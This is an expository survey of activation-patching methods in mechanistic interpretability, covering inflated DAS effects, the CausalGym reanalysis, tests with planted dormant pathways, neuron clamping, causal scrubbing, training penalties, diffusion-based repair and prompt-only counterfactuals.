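Suppose $w = (2, 0)$ and $\Delta = (1, 2)$. The output depends only on the first coordinate, which changes by 1, so the whole effect is 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz show that the best single direction lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$ and has the effect

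$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w^\top \Delta + \lVert w \rVert \lVert \Delta \rVert\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(2 + 2\sqrt{5}\big) \approx 3.24$$

| Patch | Change in the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 2) | 2 |
| Best direction, about (0.85, 0.53) | (1.62, 1) | 3.24 |
| The perpendicular direction | (−0.62, 1) | −1.24 |

Patching along the best direction moves the first coordinate by 1.62, although that coordinate differs by only 1 between the two runs. The extra movement comes from the difference in the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output. If $\Delta$ were (0, 2), patching the whole state would have an effect of 0, but patching along the best direction would still have an effect of 2, all of it due to the illusion.

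DAS tends to find such directions because cross-entropy reaches zero only when the predicted output has a probability of 1. Ordinary prompts rarely produce a probability that high, so the loss keeps falling as the effect grows beyond the network's own.

### What changing the objective does

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this at the readout, which is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Patching the whole state there reproduces the source run's output exactly. They call the resulting change in log odds between the two answers the total effect, $T$. An effect above $T$ means that the patched model favours the source's answer more strongly than the unpatched model does on the source prompt.

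They trained single directions in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. With cross-entropy, the DAS effect exceeded $T$ in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times $T$. They then trained from the same starting directions and changed only the loss, to a squared error that penalises any departure from $T$. The median result was 3.0% away from $T$. Training to match the source run's full next-token distribution also brought the effect close to $T$.

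On tasks with two possible answers, they could predict the largest possible effect before training from the angle between the average change in the state and the direction that affects the output. The median error for each model was between 2% and 6%. The median angle was 79.7°, so most of the change in the state was irrelevant to the answer and could be used to inflate the effect. By their formula, a direction can reach about 3.3 times the whole effect at that angle.

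Inside the network, the effect of patching the whole state has to be measured at each site. In six smaller models, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole-state patch at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output although the whole-state patch had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers also patched a second region of the sentence to make an effect more likely. Most of those DAS effects were small, with a median of 4% of $T$.

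Much of the inflation came through attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze all later attention weights at their base-run values, the whole-state patches kept 90% of their summed effect, but the amount by which the DAS effect exceeded theirs fell by 58%. A learned direction can make a later head attend to a site that would otherwise receive little of its attention.

Using $T$ as the target for the squared error no longer helped much here, because a single site normally produces only part of $T$. Using the site's own whole-state effect as the target brought the learned effect close to that value. But the direction was trained to match that value, so the match doesn't show that it represents the right variable. A comparison without any training is more informative. Outside IOI, patching along the difference between the average states of two classes gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect,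 and patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times. So the inflation comes from the choice of direction, and training with cross-entropy is one way to arrive at a direction that inflates the effect.

### Rereading CausalGym

The distinction matters when ranking methods. CausalGym, a 2024 benchmark by Aryaman Arora and colleagues, compares seven methods for finding directions on 29 grammatical tasks. It scores them by how far their patches move the log odds, and DAS scores clearly highest. In the published results, its median score is also two to three times that of patching the whole state.

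Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code swaps the base and source positions, which affects 19 of the tasks. On the other ten tasks, DAS beat the whole-state patch in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the remaining methods beat it in 76 of 600 comparisons. After Tanyel and Ayvaz fixed the error, DAS still beat the whole-state patch on all 19 affected tasks at each of the five sizes they reran.

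Better sites don't explain DAS's lead over the whole-state patch. CausalGym measured the whole-state effect at the sites where DAS scored best, and DAS exceeded it there by slightly more than the entire lead. CausalGym also reports selectivity, which is a method's score minus its score on a control task with arbitrary labels. On that measure, DAS beat the whole-state patch on the median task only in the two smallest of nine models.

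This undermines the ranking more than it undermines the benchmark's account of where the computation happens. When Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt one of CausalGym's maps for a model with a billion parameters, the route CausalGym had described through the layers also appeared when they patched the whole state.

### A three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect next to a whole-state patch:

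1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site, alone or together with one other region of the sentence, whichever gives the larger effect. Report a confidence interval.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
3. If the whole state has no reliable positive effect but the learned direction does, don't take the direction as evidence that the network uses the site.

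They also advise repeating the patch with attention frozen. The table shows results of the check on a small Qwen model that judges a film review ("I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it"). The last row comes from a different text, about a doctor and a vaccination. Effects are in multiples of $T$.

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Ratio | Share removed by freezing attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
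| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | – | 12% |

At "sweet", the learned direction has about the same effect as patching the whole state. At "cherished", most of the learned direction's effect is inflation. The direction at "very" and the MLP direction in the IOI experiment both fail the third step.

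### What the whole state can settle

Whole-state patching involves no training, so a training objective can't inflate its measured effect. Patching at the readout also creates no unnatural state, because everything computed afterward is identical to the source run. The same is true of replacing every position in a layer, provided that the prompts have the same length and their positions line up.

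This guarantee does not hold for a patch at a single position. For example, if the whole state at "cherished" comes from a negative review, it may clash with the state at "sweet", which still comes from the original. In Pythia-410m, patching only the adjective and the verb of such a review moved the output by about 120% of $T$ in two layers, which is further than switching to the source review moves it. Tanyel and Ayvaz respond that the right reference at such sites is the measured effect, not $T$. But they also describe this effect as what the network produces, which is too strong when the patched run mixes states from two sentences.

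A whole-state patch also shows only a net effect. Suppose the two prompts differ in two features that the network uses, one of which moves the output by 3 and the other by −1. The whole effect is 2, so a direction that correctly isolates the first feature has a ratio of 1.5. An inflated direction could give the same ratio. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this on grammatical agreement, where CausalGym's pairs change the noun as well as its number. With pairs that changed only the number, DAS exceeded $T$ by about as much as with the original pairs, so a second feature doesn't explain the excess on those tasks, though other tasks would need their own controls.

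Patching the whole state also can't show which variable a site encodes, because it transfers everything at once. A researcher who wants to change a city's language in the model's answers without changing its country needs a narrower intervention, which methods like DAS are designed to provide.

A misleading direction can also have a ratio near 1. In the three-neuron network, patching the whole state from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1 gives an output of 5. Patching only along the misleading direction also gives 5, so its ratio is exactly 1. A researcher can detect the problem only by looking inside the patched run, where the second neuron has moved from 0, its only natural value, to 2.

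## Testing whether a successful patch used the network's normal computation

A researcher can check every activation in a three-neuron network, but a language model has far too many. Researchers therefore look for a numerical test of whether a patch used the network's normal computation. The simplest tests examine only the activation at the patched site.

### Checks at the site

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, studied how a model arrives at a stated confidence such as "almost certain". They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with answers it had produced earlier and asked it to rate its confidence in each one. They replaced the answer's token vectors with averages, which lowered the ratings to the lowest class, and then restored one activation at a time. At layer 25, restoring the activation at the newline after the answer recovered 24.3% of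 the confidence, while restoring the one at the next token recovered nothing (−1.4%).

Kumaran and colleagues also measured how far their interventions had moved the activations. The cosine similarity between the altered and original activations was always above 0.99, and the ratio of their lengths was between 0.91 and 1.10. For the middle 90% of comparisons between ordinary trials, the cosine similarity ranged from 0.997 to 1.000 and the length ratio from 0.90 to 1.11. They conclude that their interventions stayed within the natural distribution.

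Before patching, the corrupted activation had a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the original at both tokens, so both patches made similarly small changes, but only the patch at the newline had an effect. The recovery therefore isn't a generic response to being disturbed. It could still come from a hidden pathway that starts at the newline, because the other patch may have had no effect only because later layers don't use that token.

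The cosine is a weak check here because activations from unrelated trials point in almost the same direction. Suppose the natural states are (100, 3, 0) and (100, −3, 0), which have a cosine of 0.9982. Changing the first to (100, 0, 5) gives a cosine of 0.9983 with the original and hardly changes the length. The new state passes both checks, although the third coordinate is always 0 in natural states. Subtracting the average activation before comparing the vectors would reveal the difference. But the activation restored in the patching experiment came from an ordinary run, so checking it alone could not find anything wrong. Only its combination with the averaged answer tokens could have been unnatural.

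The distance that the *reward-lens* library measures is called Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average natural activation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. This would detect a change in the third coordinate, because natural states don't vary in it. The weakness is in the library's 10% rule for deciding which distant states are harmful.

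A legitimate patch should often have a large effect, because researchers recognise important components by their large effects. A patch that reverses a reward model's preference between two answers must change the score by more than the original difference, so it always meets the 10% condition. For these patches, the rule depends only on the distance check.

The library also reports a reliability score, which is 1 minus the share of components with harmful patches. It warns the user when the score falls below 0.7. If a researcher patched 64 components, and 20 of them had distant states and real effects, the score would be 0.69 and trigger the warning, so finding many important components would make the experiment look unreliable. The paper introducing *reward-lens* calls this feature a partial mitigation and doesn't test whether the feature's labels are right.

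### Planting pathways in real models

To test a check, researchers need successful patches whose mechanism they already know. Liu and Chen created such patches by adding hidden pathways to four models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), two Pythia models (1.4 and 6.9 billion) and Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion). In their gender task, the model continues a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In their agreement task, it continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is".

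Each planted unit computes

$$\max(0,\; u^\top x - b)$$

where $x$ is the input to a later MLP at the final token and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly above the largest value of $u^\top x$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an intervention pushes $x$ further along $u$ than any prompt does, the unit switches on and can push the output towards one of the answers.

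Liu and Chen planted 24 units at a time and connected them to the output in four ways:

- Silent pathways use new units that affect the output directly.
- Hijacking pathways add input to one existing neuron that strongly affects the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread this input over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and stop each one from leaving its normal range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

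They ran every intervention both with the planted pathways on and with them off. They label a successful patch a wrong-mechanism success if it no longer produces the intended answer with the pathways off. This label can exaggerate a pathway's role. Suppose a patch moves the logit difference from −4 to 0.5, and a planted pathway contributes 1 of that change. With the pathway off, the patch reaches only −0.5, so it counts as a wrong-mechanism success even though the original network produced 3.5 of the 4.5 change.

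The benchmark has 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions, including whole-state patches, mean-difference patches at up to five times their usual strength, and several versions of DAS. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with silent, hijacking or distributed pathways present, the pathways supplied more than half of the final margin in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. On the agreement task, this share was at most about 7% in GPT-2 small but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. (In GPT-2 small, an added training penalty directed DAS away from the planted pathways on the gender task.)

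They also tried a restricted DAS that could use neither the 32 directions in which the site varied most nor the direction that ordinary DAS had found in the unmodified model. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, the restricted DAS still succeeded on 12–26% of examples with these three kinds of pathway, and every success relied mainly on the pathways. A high DAS score is therefore little evidence about the normal mechanism if an easier route is available.

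### Why distance fails among successful patches

Liu and Chen score each check by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, this is the probability that the check gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Below 0.5, the check tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious.

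One test measured the distance to the nearest natural state, and another measured the distance from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states. On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model and kind of pathway. On the agreement task, neither scored above 0.62. Successful patches that used a planted pathway were often closer to natural states than genuine successes were.

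Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can flip the decision through a planted pathway, while the network's own mechanism often needs a larger one. This difference depends partly on how strong they made the pathways. Pushing a unit past its threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3 (more for in-range pathways, before they limited the neurons). With weaker pathways, patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism would need larger changes. The low scores therefore don't justify treating nearby states as suspicious, but they show that a short distance doesn't guarantee that a patch used the network's normal computation.

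The same distances looked more useful, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84, when Liu and Chen included unsuccessful interventions and asked which interventions relied mainly on a planted pathway. A check can therefore seem to work when tested on successful and unsuccessful interventions together, yet fail on the successful ones that a researcher wants to interpret.

Mahalanobis distance, the measure in *reward-lens*, scored between 0.28 and 0.82 among successful patches. It was always above chance in GPT-2 small but never in Qwen2.5-7B. Grant and colleagues' procedure, which adds the unnatural part of a patched state to natural states, scored between 0.23 and 0.87 and was below chance for six of the eight model-task combinations with in-range pathways.

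### Clamping later neurons to their normal range

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention:

1. Run ordinary prompts and group them by the model's answer. For each answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the patched model and record its answer and logit difference.
3. Run the same patch again, but clamp every later neuron to its range for that answer. If a neuron is above its range, lower it to the top, and if it is below, raise it to the bottom. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the clamped results of the previous ones.
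4. Measure how much of the patched model's preference has disappeared.

They divide the loss by the typical size of the logit difference on natural prompts:

$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})\,(\mathrm{LD} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\, |\mathrm{LD}(x)|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. Suppose the typical difference is 4, the patch produces a difference of 3, and clamping reduces this to −1. The loss is 3 − (−1) = 4, so the score is 1.

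In the ReLU network that Grant and colleagues constructed, this procedure correctly distinguishes the two successful patches. For $B_1 + \delta$, the third unit outputs 0.5, but it always outputs 0 on natural class-A states. Clamping it to 0 removes the class-A answer. For $B_2 + \delta$, every unit is already in range, so clamping changes nothing. An intervention that has no effect on later neurons also scores 0, however far it moves the state.

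Among successful patches, clamping achieved AUROCs of 0.82 to 1.00 for silent, hijacking and distributed pathways in every model and task. Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check because the test measures exactly the kind of activity they planted. For a silent pathway, clamping switches off the new units, which is almost the same operation that defines the label.

One likely reason the test isn't perfect even in such an easy case is that HPC measures how much of the preference disappears, whereas the label depends on whether the answer flips. With a typical difference of 4, a pathway that adds 2 to reach a final difference of 1 determines the answer but scores only 0.5. A pathway that adds 6 to reach 10 doesn't determine the answer but scores 1.5. Researchers should therefore also report whether clamping flips the answer.

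Results from a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUROC of the clamping test fell from 0.86 to 0.76. Their main results average over many configurations, although the configurations share prompts and aren't independent.

### When every neuron stays in range

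Clamping each neuron to its normal range can't correct an unnatural combination of normal values. Suppose two later neurons range from 0 to 1 on natural inputs but are always equal, and the next layer responds to the difference between them. If a patch sets one to 1 and the other to 0, the difference is 1 instead of its usual 0. Clamping doesn't change either neuron because both values are in range.

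First projecting the pair onto the line of natural states would set both values to 0.5 and remove the difference. Liu and Chen tried a version of this. At each later layer, they replaced the activations with the closest point on a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer, then clamped them. The table gives AUROCs among successful patches with in-range pathways.

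| Model | Task | Distance from local surface | Clamping | Projection and clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Gender | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small | Agreement | 0.39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Gender | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Gender | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
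| Qwen2.5-7B | Agreement | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Projection helps a lot in the Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen, but not on the gender task in GPT-2 small or Qwen. The Qwen gender result comes from only six of 24 configurations, because the others had too few wrong-mechanism successes. Projection can also remove a real effect, as it did in the ReLU network. Liu and Chen still regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

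### Checking what the next step does with the new value

A researcher who knows what the network should do next can use another test, which doesn't depend on normal ranges. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers changed the model's internal representation of this bit at the token where the model had just written it, but left the text unchanged.

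If the edit changes the state, its effect should depend on the next move. For example, if the edit sets a bit to 0, the answer should be 0 after a move that keeps the bit and 1 after a move that flips it. A pathway that only pushes towards one answer would give the wrong answer for one of the moves.

The model's next bit matched the edited state 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same dimension. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. The researchers also copied in an activation from a real run whose next bit differed from the one the current move should produce. Under the first set of rules, the model's output matched the bit the current move should produce 80% of the time and the copied run's next bit 20%.

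This is much better evidence than a single correct answer, since a dormant pathway is unlikely to implement the right rule for several moves by accident. But few language tasks have such a clear rule. The representation was also easier to find because the model had learned to write its state at a known position.

Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector, which is built from the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that demonstrate a task. The vector produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the direct edit's 80%. But only 6–13% of its squared length was in the 16 dimensions used for that edit. The two interventions therefore made different changes at the site, although later layers might have converted one change into the other.

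### How often the problem appears in unmodified models

Planting pathways shows what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways arise naturally. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to the four original models and added the IOI task for all of them except Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successful patches with an HPC above 1, which means clamping removed more than a typical natural preference.

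For whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for every model and task. In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, when Liu and Chen excluded only the direction of greatest variation and the ordinary DAS direction. Similarly, none of its 2,232 successes had a score above 1. Liu and Chen think the real signal probably extends beyond the excluded directions, which fits Wu and colleagues' view that a successful direction can reflect real structure in the network.

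The exception was restricted DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. With the same exclusions, 49 of its 154 successes on the agreement task scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task and none of 206 on IOI. All the high scores came from patches at the final token in layer 20. The neurons involved were ones that are active on ordinary prompts but had left their normal range, not ones that are usually silent.

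Liu and Chen call these only candidates for wrong-mechanism successes. The patches produced stronger preferences than whole-state patches at the same site and were 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural states. They may have used an abnormal route, or they may have pushed the normal mechanism too hard, as DAS directions often do. A useful follow-up would be to weaken each patch until it produced a preference of normal size, then repeat the clamping test. Clamping can also overestimate a neuron's importance if later layers react to the clamp itself.

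Liu and Chen ran a positive control to find out what the low rates in the other experiments rule out. They applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways, where they knew which successes used the wrong mechanism. The threshold detected 80–94% of these successes when the planted pathway was silent, hijacking or distributed, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range.

If natural pathways resemble the planted ones, then pathways that push single neurons out of range explain at most about 1% of the standard successes (0.8% divided by a detection rate of 80%). For in-range pathways, the experiments set no useful limit. Even if 30% of successes depended on them, a test that detects 2.6% of such cases would flag only 0.8% of all successes. The detection rate for in-range pathways was zero in four of the control's eight combinations of model and task.

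The test can also miss neurons that do leave their normal range. It clamps MLP neurons only at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention or other positions. In Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B, it covers only every second one of the later MLP layers. The normal ranges come from the same prompt templates as the interventions, so they don't show what these neurons do on ordinary text.

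Stronger steering may behave differently. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors on converting verbs to the past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. They started with prompts whose examples had mismatched answers, and compared steering to activations from matching prompts with correct examples. They used as a reference the improvement from copying in the final token's activations from the correct prompts at the chosen layer and every later one.

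| Intervention at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy in the natural activation | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The natural activation at that layer has almost no effect, so the vectors can't have succeeded by recreating it. Later layers might still turn the vector into a normal representation of the task, so this doesn't show that the vectors used a hidden pathway. But in a wider set of tasks, subtracting the vector again a few layers later removed its task-specific effect, so there was no sign that this conversion happens quickly. In Llama, other vectors of the same length did little or made the answer worse, but in Qwen, a function vector for a different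 task worked at least as well as the one for the past tense.

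## Restricting interventions to states the network produces

Researchers use clamping and the other checks to examine a patch after it has succeeded. They can also restrict the intervention beforehand so that fewer unnatural states arise. The loosest restrictions limit only where the replacement values come from, while under the strictest, researchers change only the prompt and don't overwrite any activations.

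### Swapping activations that a hypothesis treats as equivalent

Causal scrubbing is a form of resample ablation that tests a whole explanation of a network. Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced it in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of variables and says which part of the network computes each one. The researcher then replaces activations in all the ways that should make no difference if the explanation is right, and measures how much performance changes.

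Suppose a network receives three numbers and predicts a true-or-false label. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is above 3, B computes whether the second is, and D outputs "true" if either is. The third number and another component, C, don't matter. Starting from the input (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

1. D should be "true" on this input. Draw a random input on which D should also be "true", such as (8, 0, 4).
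2. On (8, 0, 4), A should be "yes" and B should be "no". Draw a separate input that agrees for each, such as (4, 2, 9) for A and (1, 3, 5) for B.
3. Only the first number should matter to A, so keep the 4 and take the other two numbers from a random input before computing A. Do the same for B, keeping the 3.
4. C shouldn't matter, so compute it on a random input.
5. Feed these versions of A, B and C to D, and compare the output with the original label.

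Repeating this for many starting inputs gives the scrubbed network's average performance.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves that the variables named in the hypothesis keep their natural combinations. For example, if the first two numbers were always on the same side of 3, D would never receive a "yes" from A together with a "no" from B. But scrubbing can break correlations that the hypothesis leaves out. If the first two numbers were always equal, scrubbing could still combine an A computed from 4 with a B computed from 9. So causal scrubbing can create unnatural states even though it uses only real inputs.

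The default procedure limits this by taking all the unimportant activations that feed one step from the same random input. In the earlier example of $|a - b|$, where the two components are always equal, the hypothesis that neither matters would pass, because both values would change together and the result would stay at 0. If the researcher took the two values from separate random inputs, it would fail. According to the appendix, these procedures test subtly different hypotheses, and it is unclear which correlations a network needs.

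Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. On their scale, 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the labels. A hypothesis about which three heads carry the answer, and what two of them depend on, recovered 88% of the performance. Adding a claim about what the third head depends on reduced this to 72%. They concluded that the explanation was subtly wrong in several ways, which is probably right. But the full test combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run, so some of the missing 28% may come from the mixture rather than a mistake in the hypothesis.

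The method also helped improve an explanation. The standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35%, but the figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed information to flow along several more routes.

### False hypotheses that pass

Causal scrubbing only swaps activations between inputs with exactly the same value of a variable. If a component represents a continuous quantity such as a temperature, there may be no exact match, and the method can't use an approximate one. A very specific hypothesis may also leave nothing to swap, for example if only one text in the dataset has the required names in the required positions. And if two features always occur together in the data, a hypothesis that substitutes one for the other will pass.

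The appendix also gives a false hypothesis that makes a model look better than it is. The model has to guess the last bit of a hash (a scrambled version of a number) or answer "I don't know" for 0 points. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The model can't compute hashes, so it guesses in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and answers "I don't know" in hard mode.

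Under the false hypothesis, the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode. Half the time, scrubbing therefore replaces a hard input with an easy input on which the model guesses the correct answer to the hard one. This raises the model's average score in hard mode from 0 to 5 points. Its average in easy mode drops to 0.25 because half of its guesses become "I don't know", but its overall average still rises from 0.25 to about 2.6.

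A score so far above the original would make most researchers suspicious. The danger is greater in a larger hypothesis, where a gain like this could hide the damage from parts the hypothesis has missed. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary add details to the hypothesis and see whether the score changes much. Here, adding the game mode as a variable would prevent the bad swaps. But the researchers didn't know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the network in incompatible ways.

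In later comments on the original post, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, regretted assuming that scores such as 20% or 50% were easy to interpret. A low score shows that the hypothesis made a wrong prediction about some set of swaps, but not how much of the mechanism is missing. Shlegeris also wrote that the team abandoned interpretability research within a few months because of its negative results.

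### Adding a penalty to DAS

DAS needs a different kind of restriction, because its training can actively seek out unnatural states. Several proposals change what the training rewards.

The mildest constrains only the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a version of DAS by Bao and colleagues (2026), called CDAS, which trains the patched run to match the source run's whole next-token distribution. If $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions and $m$ is their average, the loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

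$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m)$$

If the source run gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7, ordinary DAS would score a patch higher for raising it to 0.99, but this loss would penalise the excess. The loss therefore removes the incentive behind the inflated effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured. However, a patch could still produce the right output by a route the network doesn't naturally use. The misleading direction in the three-neuron network reproduces the source run's output exactly, so matching outputs can't rule it out. The source run is also a good target only if the variable under study is its only difference from the base run.

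Grant and colleagues constrain the patched state itself, using what they call a counterfactual latent loss. Suppose that a patch should give one variable its source value and leave another at its base value. They collect natural states from inputs that already have this combination of values and average them. The loss pulls the patched state $\hat h$ towards this average:

$$h_{\mathrm{CL}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h(x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\mathrm{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

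Researchers can add this to the usual DAS loss with an adjustable weight. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, small values of this weight reduced the earth mover's distance from natural states without lowering interchange accuracy.

Grant and colleagues also tried the loss alone, applied only to the directions that carry the variables. On a synthetic task with ten classes arranged in a grid of two features, ordinary DAS produced a distance of 0.032 along those features and an accuracy of 99.7%. The new loss produced a distance of 0.007 and an accuracy of 99.9%, even though this training never used the network's output. They then trained on one group of classes and tested on another with different spacing, and the new loss again did better.

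This method needs natural examples of the intended combination, and their average may not be a natural state. In the ReLU network, the average of the two class-A states scores 0, so this loss would pull a patch meant to produce class A towards a point that the network assigns to class B. Labelling the two kinds of class-A state separately would avoid the problem, but the researcher would have to know that there are two kinds. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller distance lowers the risk of using a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it.

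Liu and Chen instead penalise the patch's effect on later layers. They fit a flat subspace to each later MLP layer's natural activations for the intended answer, then add five times the patched run's average relative distance from these subspaces to the DAS loss. They tested this in GPT-2 small with planted pathways. The table gives results for the gender task. Its "planted" figures are the share of successes in which the planted pathways supplied more than half of the final margin. As before, restricted DAS can't use the directions where the genuine signal is strongest.

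| Method | Pathway | Success, no penalty | Planted | Success, with penalty | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Silent | 98.0% | 98.5% | 87.0% | 4.5% |
| DAS | Hijacking | 94.0% | 100% | 88.0% | 4.7% |
| DAS | Distributed | 96.0% | 100% | 89.0% | 4.5% |
| Restricted DAS | Silent | 52.5% | 100% | 41.0% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS | Hijacking | 66.0% | 100% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Restricted DAS | Distributed | 34.5% | 100% | 30.0% | 92.3% |

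This is an impressive result for ordinary DAS, because nearly all the successes moved to the model's own computation with a small loss of accuracy. But the penalty only makes training less likely to use the planted route, and training often still used it when the genuine signal was out of reach. A researcher working on an unmodified network doesn't know whether the genuine signal is within reach, so success under the penalty is not enough to show that the route is natural.

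The experiment provides little evidence about in-range pathways, which were the hardest to detect. Ordinary DAS didn't rely on them in these runs, so the penalty had nothing to correct. Liu and Chen haven't tested the penalty on larger models.

### Moving an altered state back

Another approach is to let the intervention produce any state and then move the result to a nearby natural one. Simple projections can move it to the wrong place, as the convex-hull example showed. Luo, Feng and colleagues (*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, 2026) therefore learned the shape of the natural distribution from data. They trained diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators, on a billion activations from the middle layer of Llama models processing web text.

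During training, they mix a real activation $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = (1 - t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

The diffusion model learns to predict $\epsilon - z_0$ and uses this prediction to remove noise. To repair an altered activation, Luo and colleagues mix it with an equal amount of noise ($t = 0.5$) and remove the noise in 20 steps. Adding more noise lets the model correct more of what is unnatural, but also loses more of the original activation.

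They applied this to 500 steering directions from a sparse autoencoder for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At the same strength of the intended concept, the repaired activations produced more fluent text, as graded by a language model. This is good evidence that some steering failures come from unnatural states, and it makes the method attractive for controlling models.

It is less clear whether repair helps explain a mechanism. The diffusion model processes one token's activation at a time and has no information about the prompt, so a repaired state can be natural on its own but inconsistent with the states at other positions. The repair may also change the variable the researcher meant to set, or add something unintended.

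The diffusion model changes even natural activations. Noising and denoising unaltered activations raised the language model's loss by 0.051, while rebuilding them with a sparse autoencoder raised it by 0.198. The Fréchet distance, which compares averages and covariances, was 5.93 between real activations and those the diffusion model generated from pure noise, compared with 2.60 between two real samples, though generated and real activations looked almost the same when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation.

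*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for scoring input features, describes a similar difficulty. Methods that stay close to natural inputs depend on a generative model, which researchers must then show is faithful. The survey expresses doubt that standard quality scores, including one based on the Fréchet distance, are suitable for showing this.

### Changing only the prompt

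If nobody overwrites an activation, the network computes every state itself, so no unnatural combination can arise for the text it was given. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* to study how a suggestion in the prompt affects a model's written reasoning. Their models judged descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong.

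Sampled responses to the same prompt vary a lot, so Im and colleagues take a response the model has already written and feed it in after both the prompt with the suggestion and the prompt without it. They compare the two next-token distributions at every position. Any difference must come from the suggestion, since the rest of the text is the same. When an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model generated its own answers, the suggestion lowered its accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, though the researchers found explicit mentions of the suggestion in only 113 of 500 responses.

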